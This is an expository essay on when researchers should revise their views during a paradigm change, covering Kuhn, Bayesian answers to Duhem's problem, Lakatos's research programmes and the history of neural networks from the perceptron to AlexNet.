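# When researchers should revise their views as a research paradigm changes

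## What a paradigm is, and what a researcher can revise

A research paradigm is the set of achievements, methods and standards that a community of researchers shares and uses to choose problems and judge solutions. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, gave the word this meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that a science goes through long settled periods, interrupted by occasional revolutions in which one paradigm replaces another. Researchers working during such a change have to decide how much of what they believe, do and recommend they should revise.

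Computer vision, the attempt to make programs recognise what is in an image, went through a paradigm change in 2012. Until then, a program usually began by computing features, which are numerical summaries of an image, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch. Researchers designed these features by hand; the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives SIFT, SURF and HOG as examples. Suppose a researcher had spent ten years on them. What should she have changed when a program that used none of them won the field's main competition by a wide margin?

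The winning program was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes the result to the next layer. Training means showing the network labelled examples and gradually adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. The features form in the layers during training, without anyone writing them.

The competition used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every team trained on the same 1.2 million or so images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored the programs on images whose labels they had withheld. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that its network, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An error means that the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026)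 gives the winning figure as 16.4%, and the 2010 winner's as 28.2%. The runner-up's error rate was two points lower than the 2010 winner's, and AlexNet's was about ten points lower still on either figure.

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Kuhn's account begins with an exemplar, a piece of research so successful that others model their own on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry as one of Kuhn's examples. An exemplar gives researchers new problems, ways to approach them, and the standard for judging whether an attempt has worked. Kuhn sometimes used "paradigm" for the exemplar alone and sometimes for everything a community shares, including its theories, instruments and values.

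Once a community has a paradigm, it settles into what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. Someone doing a crossword assumes that it has an answer and that the usual methods will find it. Machine learning has an unusually clear shared standard. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm depends largely on whether it beats the best existing score on a relevant benchmark, a fixed set of test problems.

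Researchers eventually meet an anomaly, a result that their paradigm did not lead them to expect and that they cannot yet explain. They usually carry on with their work. Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their own theories, thought this attitude dogmatic and a danger to science. Schindler defends it in *Normal Science*. Researchers adopted the paradigm because it solved problems that its rivals could not, no theory fits all the facts, and a scientist who stops to examine every misfit gets little done. For some sixty years after Newton published his *Principia*, astronomers could not make his theory fit the orbit of the moon. A few proposed changing the law of gravitation, but a solution found in 1750 left the law unchanged. The drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers noticed in 1859, seemed to be a similar problem, but no one found a solution within Newton's theory,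 and it took Einstein's theory to explain it. Astronomers could not have told from the anomalies alone which one would require a new theory.

When anomalies pile up, or one of them disrupts everyday work, scientists lose confidence in their paradigm and the field enters a crisis. On Kuhn's view, it makes sense for most scientists to look for a new framework only then: "retooling is an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* stresses that even in a crisis, scientists keep the old paradigm until they have another to replace it. If a rival wins general agreement, that is a revolution, and a new period of normal science begins. The new paradigm usually fails to explain something that the old one could. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off,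 could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. The oxygen theory that replaced phlogiston could not explain this at first.

The events of 2012 fit this sequence only in part, because no obvious crisis came first. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, write that the mainstream of machine learning largely failed to anticipate the shift. Researchers had discussed deep neural networks for decades, but most thought them computationally impractical and lacking in theoretical elegance. Confidence in the older approach fell only after its rival had succeeded, but then it fell quickly. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep neural networks, and in 2014 almost all the teams did.

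### Rival standards and good reasons

Kuhn said that successive paradigms are incommensurable, a word he took from geometry, where no unit measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. He meant that rival camps differ partly in their concepts and partly in their standards. For example, "mass" means different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's, and two schools may disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Some of his remarks suggest that the camps also see different things when they look at the same scene. He thought people could still compare the theories, just as they can compare a side with a diagonal. In machine learning the difference lay mostly in standards. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that as deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, became dominant, researchers came to favour tests with plenty of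 data and computing power, which suit it. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, because the reviewers wanted insight into how to design a vision system and did not think a neural network provided it, even with a low error rate.

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five qualities that scientists in all camps want in a theory. It should be accurate, so that its consequences agree with observation. It should be consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. Its scope should extend well beyond the facts it started from. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it should be fruitful, leading researchers to new findings.

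People who accept the whole list can still disagree. For example, two astronomers around 1560 might compare Ptolemy's system, which has the earth at the centre, with Copernicus's newer one, which has the sun there. Accuracy does not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favours Ptolemy, because the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required the earth to stay still. Simplicity depends on what each astronomer counts. One who calculates planetary positions has about the same amount of work with either system. One who wants to explain why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards needs two circles for each planet in Ptolemy's system and only one in Copernicus's. The first can therefore keep Ptolemy's system and the second adopt Copernicus's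 without either misapplying the list.

The philosopher Samir Okasha goes further and argues that the criteria cannot fix a choice between theories at all. He treats the ranking of theories on each criterion like one voter's ballot, and applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule can combine several rankings into one while meeting a few modest conditions. Marcoci and Nguyen, in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, answer him by drawing on the subjective elements that Kuhn had included in the choice from the start. Arrow's theorem also needs at least three options, and most of Kuhn's own examples have two.

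Kuhn argued that no proof can force a scientist to adopt a new paradigm. Critics drew the stronger conclusion that he had made theory change irrational, a matter of "mob psychology", which Kuhn called a total misunderstanding. He thought historians could find people who resisted for unreasonably long, such as Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, but could not find the moment at which resistance became illogical.

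McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, takes Kuhn's "good reasons" to be real reasons, which move people towards a new paradigm but never compel anyone. He thinks the process stays rational because the criteria for judging theories outlast the change, though whether they always do depends on how deep the revolution is. The discovery of X-rays changed laboratory practice but not theory. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen was a much bigger change, but as far as he can tell Priestley and Lavoisier judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, perhaps with different weights. The revolution from Copernicus to Newton went deeper, because it changed what counted as evidence. Even there, he argues, Galileo could begin by attacking Aristotle's physics on its own terms. McMullin also thinks that Kuhn understated the reasons available to early Copernicans when he described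 the appeal of the new system as a matter of taste. Copernicus could explain why Venus and Mercury stay close to the sun in the sky, whereas Ptolemy had to stipulate it.

The change in computer vision was not especially deep by McMullin's measure, because the two camps could judge results by the same error rates even though they disagreed about the value of insight.

The reading of Kuhn as a rationalist faces a serious objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* says roughly that if no rules govern the choice of theory, and we are to trust it because properly trained people make it, then perhaps a purely sociological explanation would do just as well. The entry finds no satisfactory answer so far. The researcher who has worked on features for ten years has a more practical problem. Kuhn's five criteria identify what counts in favour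 of a theory, but not how far she should revise her views or in what respect.

### Four things a researcher can revise

A researcher can "adopt" a theory in several senses. She can believe it to some degree, called her credence, which she can express as a probability between 0 and 1. She can accept it, which means using it as a basis for further argument without stopping to defend it each time. Engineers accept Newton's mechanics in this sense when they plot a rocket's course to the moon, although they know that Einstein's theory is better. She can work on it, which philosophers call "pursuit". Pursuit does not require belief, and Larry Laudan gave separate rules for what to accept and what to pursue. She can also base her public advice on it when she tells students, funders and governments what to do.

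One event can call for a change in some of these and not in others because they depend on different things. Credence should depend only on the evidence. Acceptance also depends on how much the researcher plans to build on the claim and how hard that work would be to undo. Her choice of work depends on what she could find out, what she is good at and what everyone else is already doing. With advice, other people suffer the consequences of a mistake, and often they cannot check the reasoning.

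Jitendra Malik, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how this went in 2012. Malik, a vision researcher and by his own account a sceptic, had told Geoffrey Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would convince people. He was in the room when Hinton's group presented them. Everyone was impressed, but some doubted that success at labelling whole images would carry over to finding the objects inside them, or that other groups could repeat it. It was also unclear why the training method should find a good solution, since it is only sure to find one that small adjustments cannot improve. Both sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to investigate. Within a year or two, Malik writes, the evidence was quite clear. Part of it came from R-CNN, a system that adapted the network to detecting objects and matched or beat the best results on an established test.

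So the researcher should have become nearly certain, that same day, that a neural network could beat hand-designed features at labelling ImageNet photographs. She should have become only somewhat more confident in the larger claim that learned features would win across computer vision. Some of her beliefs needed no revision because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes, the lowest layers of AlexNet had learned feature extractors that looked rather like the traditional ones.

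Her choice of what to work on is a different matter, as some invented numbers show. Suppose her credence in the larger claim rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after the competition. Suppose also that a year spent on her own features is worth 1, and a year spent on neural networks is worth 5 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Before the competition, switching had an expected value of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so she was right to keep working on her features. Afterwards it was 0.4 × 5 = 2, so she should switch, even though she still thinks the claim is more likely false than true and should not rest other arguments on it. Malik's sceptics did something similar when they tested a result they doubted.

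Bao and colleagues followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active in machine learning before AlexNet. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics tended to publish more, but after the shift their papers tended to have less impact. These correlations do not show what any one person would have gained by moving to new topics, but they suggest that the best choice of work depended partly on what a researcher wanted from it.

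Giving advice requires even more caution. At a credence of 0.4, she could reasonably tell a student to learn the new method alongside the old one. But telling a funding agency to stop paying for hand-designed features would have been reckless, since she thought that would more likely than not be a mistake.

Researchers who study language face similar choices about large language models. These are neural networks that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on them. A linguist could start using one in her work without changing any of her views about how children learn to speak.

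Researchers' advice on AI risk can differ widely from what their beliefs about its probability alone would suggest. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, above all by acting on aims its makers did not intend. A researcher who puts the chance of this at 5% thinks it probably will not happen, but may still urge governments to take precautions because the loss would be so great. A colleague who also says 5% may oppose the same precautions as too expensive or ineffective. Since the two already agree on the probability, it would take evidence about the precautions to bring their advice together.

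## How far a failed prediction should lower belief in a theory

In the invented example of the vision researcher, her credence that learned features would win across computer vision rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after AlexNet's victory. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows what would justify a rise of that size. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a theory are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If T is the theory and E is the new evidence, the rule is:

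odds on T after E = odds on T before E × (probability of E if T is true ÷ probability of E if T is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The researcher's odds went from 1/9 to 2/3, a sixfold increase. She was right to move that far if AlexNet's victory was six times as probable with the larger claim true as with it false. If the victory had been equally probable either way, the ratio would have been 1 and her credence should have stayed at 0.1. Philosophers call the starting credence the prior and the result the posterior, and they call people who think credences should change this way Bayesians.

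A failed prediction is hard to interpret because a theory rarely predicts anything on its own. To predict where the moon will be next year, an astronomer needs both Newton's laws and the auxiliary assumption that nothing she has left out disturbs the orbit much. If the moon turns up somewhere else, the laws and the assumption cannot both be true, but the observation does not show which is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906.

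Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, agree with Duhem that logic alone cannot show whether a failed prediction is due to a false theory or a false auxiliary assumption. The orbits of the moon and Mercury both differed from predictions in ways that looked alike to astronomers, but only Mercury's required a new theory. Bayesians think that probability can help, because a scientist may have trusted the theory and the auxiliary assumption to different degrees beforehand, and because the observed result may be less surprising if one of them is false than if the other is.

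### Prout's hypothesis

The textbook example is William Prout's 1815 suggestion that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis* explains that he had noticed that many elements had weights at or very near such multiples, and speculated that the other elements were made of hydrogen. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.83, but the hypothesis required 36. Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson kept the hypothesis and blamed the measurements.

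Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, philosophers who defend the Bayesian approach, set out to show that this was reasonable. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) gives their starting figures. Prout's hypothesis, T, has a prior probability of 0.9. The assumption that the measurements were accurate enough to test it, A, has a prior probability of 0.6. T and A are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other.

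The calculation also requires the probability of measuring 35.83 in each case. It is 0 if T and A are both true. This example uses 0.02 if T is true and A is false, and 0.01 if T is false, whether or not A is true. The 0.01 is somewhat reasonable because, if atomic weights follow no pattern, any particular pair of digits after the decimal point has a chance of about one in a hundred. The 0.02 is higher because, if the true weight is 36 and the measurement is poor, values close to 36 should be more common than that.

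| | Probability beforehand | Probability of measuring 35.83 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082. The case in which T is true and A is false makes up 0.0072 of that, so the credence in T should be 0.0072/0.0082, or about 0.88. The credence in A should be 0.0006/0.0082, or about 0.07. A chemist who started with these credences should keep the hypothesis and stop trusting the measurements. Howson and Urbach found that the same conclusion holds with a prior for T below 0.9. If the credence in T starts at 0.7, it falls to 0.65, and the credence in A falls to 0.21.

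The odds form gives the same answer for T more quickly. If T is true, the anomaly can happen only if A is false, which has a probability of 0.4. The anomaly then has a probability of 0.02, so its probability given T is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. If T is false, the anomaly has a probability of 0.01. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.008 / 0.01 = 0.8, and the odds on T fall from 9 to 7.2.

### How small revisions add up

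Kuhn's scientists keep working despite a few anomalies but lose confidence as more appear. The same arithmetic shows how both reactions could be rational. Suppose chemists find anomalies in other elements too. Suppose also that each measurement depends on a new assumption with a prior of 0.6, that the other numbers stay the same, and that the results are independent given whether T is true. Each anomaly then multiplies the odds on T by 0.8.

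After two anomalies the credence in T is 0.85, after five it is 0.75, and after nine it is about 0.55. The tenth lowers it to about 0.49, so T is now slightly more likely to be false than true. A chemist who treated each anomaly as too small to matter, and went back to 0.9 every time, would never reach this conclusion. If she already expects to find more anomalies, she should lower her credence now rather than wait until she finds them.

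The total changes a great deal if the anomalies are not independent. Suppose all ten come from weighing one sample of chlorine on one balance. Given the first result, the other nine are nearly certain whether T is true or false, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds should stay near 7.2.

The ten anomalies might concern different elements but all depend on one shared assumption, such as the soundness of a purification method. A chemist who still believes T after the first anomaly has then already concluded that the method is unsound, so she needs no new explanation for the second. With the numbers above, the second anomaly would even raise the odds on T, from 7.2 to 14.4, because an unsound method is twice as likely to produce a near miss if Prout was right. So before she adds up the anomalies, she has to ask how many separate assumptions would have to be false if the theory were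 true.

### Dorling on Newton and the moon

The philosopher Jon Dorling made the Bayesian treatment well known in 1979 with a case in which scientists saw the same observation first as a success for Newton's theory and then as a failure. The moon appears to speed up slightly over long periods. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed amount, and scientists regarded this as a triumph. In the nineteenth century John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observation. Scientists treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment.

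Dorling argued that this reaction was rational, although it looks biased. T is Newton's theory, again with a prior of 0.9. A is the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation are too small to matter, again with a prior of 0.6. (If the earth's rotation slows down, days get longer and the moon seems to go faster.) Dorling estimated that the observation was fifty times as probable if A was false as if A was true and T was false. After the failed prediction, the probability of T falls only to 0.897, while the probability of A falls to 0.003.

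*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) later explained where the fifty came from. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory could not account for the moon's acceleration either. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce such an effect, but it was usually far too large. Dorling guessed that theories that could account for the acceleration made up about 2% of the probability a scientist of the time would have given to Newton being wrong. Nearly all the rivals therefore also needed A to be false. A failure that counts about equally against every theory gives no reason to switch, and the likelihood ratio for T was 100/103.

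A success would have changed the credence in T far more than the failure did. If Laplace had been right, it would have risen to 0.996, because Newton's theory would have predicted a value that Dorling thought had only a one in twenty chance of turning up by luck. That would have multiplied the odds on T by about 30. If each failure lowers the odds by 3%, it would take more than a hundred independent failures to cancel one such success.

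In 1979 Dorling said that this attitude to refutations was justified only if T was substantially more probable than not and no plausible rival could readily explain the anomaly. He thought that Marxists could not defend their theory in this way. Marx had predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose, as rival theories would have led people to expect. In the moon example, if every rival had predicted the moon's acceleration, the probability of T would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.78. If scientists had also been 95% sure of A, it would have fallen to 0.31.

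*The Duhem Problem* argues that the method therefore fails in a crisis, when two major theories compete and we need help most. This seems too harsh, because Bayes' rule can handle a strong rival. If the rival predicts the anomaly, the anomaly lowers belief in the other theory by more. The method is hard to apply in a crisis because each theory has a long record of successes and failures, each with its own auxiliary assumptions, and nobody has credences for all those assumptions.

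### Kuhn's criteria as prior probabilities

Kuhn believed that scientists rely on judgements of plausibility that no logic of confirmation could capture. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher who wanted to reconcile Kuhn with the logicians, proposed in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* (1990) that these judgements are the prior probabilities already included in Bayes' rule. His *The Appraisal of Theories* (1991) calls this the most natural way to understand the priors.

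Suppose the two astronomers of 1560 consider only the Copernican and Ptolemaic systems. The one who cares most about agreement with the physics of the day might put the odds on Copernicus against Ptolemy at 1 to 9. The one who likes Copernicus's simpler explanation of why planets seem to move backwards might put them at 3 to 2. Both systems predict the positions of the planets about equally well, so those observations have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely change either astronomer's odds. Suppose they then learn of an observation that is twenty times as probable if Copernicus is right. The first astronomer's odds become 20 to 9, a credence of 0.69 in Copernicus, and the second's become 30 to 1, a credence of 0.97. Neither was irrational to begin with, and both now think Copernicus is more likely to be right.

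This preserves Kuhn's view that reasonable people can disagree during a revolution, and it adds a reason to expect them to agree eventually. But it sets no lower limit on a reasonable prior. An astronomer who started at odds of 1 to 9 million would need six independent observations of that strength before she favoured Copernicus, while her colleague who started at 1 to 9 needed one.

### Choosing the numbers afterwards

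The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects mainly to this freedom. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) calls Dorling's analysis a homework problem in which a student is given the scientists' conclusion and must find credences that would have led them to it. A clever enough student can nearly always do so. Swapping T and A throughout Dorling's credences would lead scientists to blame Newton's theory and keep the assumption about the tides. She concludes that the method can reconstruct a verdict but cannot show that it was correct. John Earman, who is more sympathetic to Bayesians, called the method a "highly qualified success" but still found it an illuminating way to represent the problem.

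Dorling has a partial answer, because exchanging the priors alone does not shift the blame to Newton's theory. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the failed prediction lowers them to 0.56 and 0.067, so the failure still counts mainly against the assumption, even though scientists had trusted it more. Shifting the blame would also require exchanging the probabilities of the evidence, which means claiming that most alternatives to Newton's theory would have led astronomers to expect what they saw. Someone who knows the rival theories can check that claim, so it is harder than a prior to invent afterwards.

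Prout's case is weaker. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists on the Continent were always sceptical of his hypothesis, so 0.9 describes at most the views of his supporters, who were mainly in England. It also notes that the near-whole numbers that suggested the hypothesis presumably came from the same sort of measurements as the figure for chlorine. Measurements too poor to count against Prout would also have been too poor to give him much support. In Bayesian terms, T and A were not independent, so a chemist who lost faith in A also had less reason to believe T. A researcher can protect herself to some extent by writing down, before she sees the result, how far she trusts her assumptions.

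Even an honest researcher may not know how probable the evidence is if T is false, because "T is false" covers every rival, including hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet, and no one can calculate what those would predict. Dorling's prior of 0.9 for T leaves only 0.1 for all the rivals together. Mayo contrasts this with the advice of Abner Shimony, himself a kind of Bayesian, to leave a fairly large share of the probability for theories not yet considered.

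Salmon avoids this problem by comparing theories only with one another. The odds on Newton's theory against a particular rival depend on how well each predicted the evidence, and unknown theories don't affect them. But a researcher learns only which of the two is more probable, and both may be improbable. Odds of 2 to 1 are compatible with credences of 0.6 and 0.3, and also with 0.02 and 0.01. Knowing the odds may be enough to choose which theory to work on, but it is a poor basis for public advice.

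### Dividing the blame without knowing the rivals

Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, argued in 2001 that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. He proposed a way to divide the blame that does not need the probability of the evidence under the rivals. He considered only the effect of learning that T and A cannot both be true, and left aside anything else the evidence might reveal. If T and A are independent, his rule multiplies the odds on T by the probability that A is false, and the odds on A by the probability that T is false.

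In Prout's case, the odds on the theory T fall from 9 to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, a credence of 0.78. The odds on the assumption A fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, a credence of 0.13. The rule has two attractive features. A failed prediction lowers belief in a theory more when the accompanying assumption was more trusted, and belief always falls more for whichever of the two was less credible.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it looks. His result agrees with the full calculation only if the evidence is exactly as probable when T is true and A is false as it is when T is false. With the numbers used here for Prout, the evidence is twice as probable when T is true and A is false, so the full calculation gives odds of 7.2 instead of 3.6. For the moon, it is about 2.4 times as probable.

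Whether the theory or the assumption loses more probability can depend on whether scientists use the full calculation or Strevens's rule. In Dorling's variant where scientists begin with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the assumption about the tides, the full calculation leaves the theory at 0.56 and makes the assumption very improbable. Strevens's rule reduces the theory to 0.13 and leaves the assumption at 0.78. Dorling had warned against supposing that the least probable hypothesis generally suffers most. Here, that would lead scientists to give up Newton's theory over a result that hardly any of its rivals could explain. Strevens presented his rule as an idealisation, and it isolates one part of the effect. But Fitelson and Waterman seem right that it cannot represent the whole effect when something is known about the rivals. When nothing is known about them, the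 rule amounts to a guess that they account for the result as well as the theory does without the assumption.

Mayo thinks the scientists should test the assumption. She objects to the 0.003 in Dorling's analysis because it implies that scientists should be almost certain that tidal friction matters, when nobody has given direct evidence that it does. On her view, the anomaly showed only that they had no good grounds for blaming Newton's theory. To blame the tides, they needed a severe test, one that the claim about tidal friction would probably have failed if it were false. The tides do slow the earth's rotation, but establishing that took further work.

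A Bayesian can accept this advice, because better evidence about A changes how much the next anomaly should count. Suppose chemists improve their methods until they are 95% sure that a measurement is accurate enough, and chlorine still does not fit. The probability of the anomaly if Prout was right is now 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, against 0.01 if he was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.1, so this single result lowers the odds on his hypothesis about as much as ten of the earlier anomalies combined. Something like this happened to the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who by the middle of the century had concluded that Prout's law was an illusion. Chlorine did not fit because it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, not because the measurements were wrong. The two kinds have weights close to 35 and 37, and chemists could not separate or detect them by chemical methods. Prout and Stas had both assumed, without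 questioning it, that a pure element contains atoms of only one weight.

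## Judging whether a line of research is still progressing, with neural networks as the case

When Stas rejected Prout's hypothesis in 1860, the Swiss chemist Jean Charles Marignac disagreed at once. Marignac accepted that Stas had measured carefully, but thought that imperfect methods might still explain why the atomic weights were not whole numbers. The two men had the same results but differed over whether chemists should keep purifying elements in the hope of getting better results. That decision depends both on how likely a chemist thinks Prout's hypothesis is and on whether the work has been making progress.

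Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher and colleague of Popper's in London, tried to define "leading somewhere". In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that we should appraise a whole research programme rather than a single theory. A research programme is a series of theories that keep the same central claims while their auxiliary assumptions change. Lakatos called the central claims the "hard core" and the auxiliary assumptions the "protective belt", because researchers respond to a failed prediction by changing an assumption and leaving the core alone.

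### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Anyone can protect a theory in this way, so Lakatos looked at what the changes achieve. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something the last one did not, and if observation at least occasionally confirms one of these predictions. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away past failures.

Imre Lakatos imagined a planet that strays slightly from the path Newton's laws predict. An astronomer suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it, and calculates where to look. If telescopes find nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet, and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he blames its instruments. He never blames Newton's laws, but each of his suggestions is a new claim that someone can check. An astronomer who declared the planet an exception to Newton's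 laws would predict nothing new.

In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the position calculated from the motion of Uranus. They also tried to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, but searched for decades inside that orbit without finding one.

Lakatos sided with Marignac about Prout. The search for pure elements had overturned one accepted theory of purification after another, which was progress even though chlorine still did not fit. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that the measured atomic weights might be averages. He was right, but the theories he then proposed for separating the different atoms were wrong. Ernest Rutherford's school found the solution after 1910 while working on a different problem, so a chemist who had sided with Marignac in 1860 would have waited fifty years for it.

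### How long to keep going

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and best-known critic, thought that this kind of waiting ruined the account. Lakatos allowed a losing programme to recover at any time by producing a new version with a confirmed new prediction. Feyerabend replied that this standard has practical force only with a time limit. Without one, it never gives researchers a reason to abandon a programme, since anyone who may wait ten years may as well wait eleven. But any limit would be arbitrary, because the programme might recover the year after.

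Lakatos answered in the early 1970s by dropping the idea that his standard should make researchers abandon a programme. He thought a researcher could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, provided that she did not deny how badly it was doing or deceive herself about the risk. He also wanted a public record of each programme's successes and failures. Of the four things a researcher can revise, this record should affect her credence and her advice, but leave her free to choose her work.

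This is a sensible reply, but Lakatos added that journals should refuse papers that merely defend a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse to fund it. That in effect brings back the time limit, because few people can carry on for long without publications or grants.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a rule for when researchers should move to a new approach. They should accept the approach with the best overall record of solving problems, after allowing for how important the problems are and for the difficulties the approach has left or created. They should pursue the approach that is currently solving problems fastest. Suppose an old approach has solved 100 problems and solves 2 more each year, while a new one has solved 5 and solves 4 more each year. The new approach will need nearly fifty years to catch up, so under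 Laudan's rule researchers should keep accepting the old one, but they already have reason to work on the new one. The rule's weaknesses are that someone has to decide which problems count and that a high rate over a few years may be luck.

This distinction would have helped geologists in the 1920s. Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, but he could not convincingly explain what moved them. Alexander du Toit supplied more evidence in the early 1920s, and Arthur Holmes and others proposed mechanisms later in the decade. *Scientific Disagreements* (Šešelja, 2026) summarises a 2012 study by Šešelja and Erik Weber, which concluded that the theory was worth pursuing on the arguments available at the time. Many North American earth scientists nevertheless considered it futile, and some ridiculed it. Research on drift largely stopped for thirty years, until the theory returned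 in the 1960s as plate tectonics. Those who doubted Wegener had good reason not to accept his theory yet, but the lack of an agreed mechanism was also a reason for some of them to look for one.

### The perceptron and the 1969 proof

Neural networks went through two periods of neglect before their success in 2012. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos and a Theory of Rationality*, notes that even Lakatos thought we can identify the core of a programme only with hindsight. In hindsight, the core of neural network research was the claim that a network of simple units can acquire complicated abilities if a training procedure adjusts its weights to fit examples. Assumptions about the number of layers, the choice of training procedure, and the amount of data and computing power were auxiliary.

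The philosopher Ravit Dotan and the computer scientist Smitha Milli draw this comparison in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. When a network fails, researchers committed to networks adjust its design, or say that it needed more data or computing power. Dotan and Milli also point out that, unlike a theory, a type of model does not consist of hypotheses. But researchers have hypotheses about how well it will work, and those can turn out to be wrong.

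Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, described his perceptron in 1958. The hardware version he built had 400 light sensors, and electric motors turned dials to change the weights during training, according to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and other kinds of AI. After a wrong answer, the training rule adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the right answer. Mathematicians proved that if any setting of the weights would classify all the training examples correctly, the rule would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The publicity went much further, with the *New York Times* reporting in July 1958 that the finished machine, expected in about a year, would recognise its surroundings without human training.

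Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined what such a machine could do in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The simplest limit concerns a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs, with weights a and b, is greater than a threshold t. Suppose we want it to switch on only when exactly one input is 1, a function known as XOR.

- When only one input is 1, the unit must be on, so a > t and b > t.
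- When both inputs are 0, it must be off, so t is at least 0.
- When both inputs are 1, it must be off, so a + b is at most t.

These conditions contradict one another, because if a and b are each greater than t, and t is not negative, then a + b must also be greater than t. No weights satisfy all of the conditions, so training cannot find any.

Minsky and Papert proved stronger results about machines in which fixed detectors, each taking input from part of an image, feed a single layer of adjustable weights. For example, such a machine can tell whether an image contains an odd number of dark dots only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image.

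A second layer of adjustable weights solves XOR. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, and another that both are. An output unit that gives the "at least one" unit a positive weight and the "both" unit a negative weight can then get every case right. Such a network was hard to train because Rosenblatt's rule requires the correct output for every unit, and a training example gives only the correct final output. Minsky and Papert had no proof that this problem was insoluble. They reported an "intuitive judgment" that extending the machine to more layers would be "sterile", and called testing that judgment an important research problem.

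Many people later remembered Minsky and Papert's book as having shown that neural networks could make no progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the official history and traces it to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field, and its researchers had to justify their claim to money and authority. Olazaran found much more room for different readings of the result among researchers who worked on the problems themselves. Papert (1988) himself compared the official history to a fairy tale.

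The proof was also only one reason people left. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had developed its own trainable units, had already failed to find a good way to train several layers and had turned to signal processing. Rosenblatt died in 1971. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small circle of symbolic researchers at three universities received 75% of the money the US Air Force and the Defense Department's research agency gave to AI between 1964 and 1974.

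Lakatos would have let a researcher stay with neural networks in 1969 if she was honest about their record. The networks had a training rule backed by a proof and had recognised some simple patterns, but the public promises had not come true. Adding more layers was the obvious change to make, but nobody could yet train them, so the change led to no new results and the programme had stalled.

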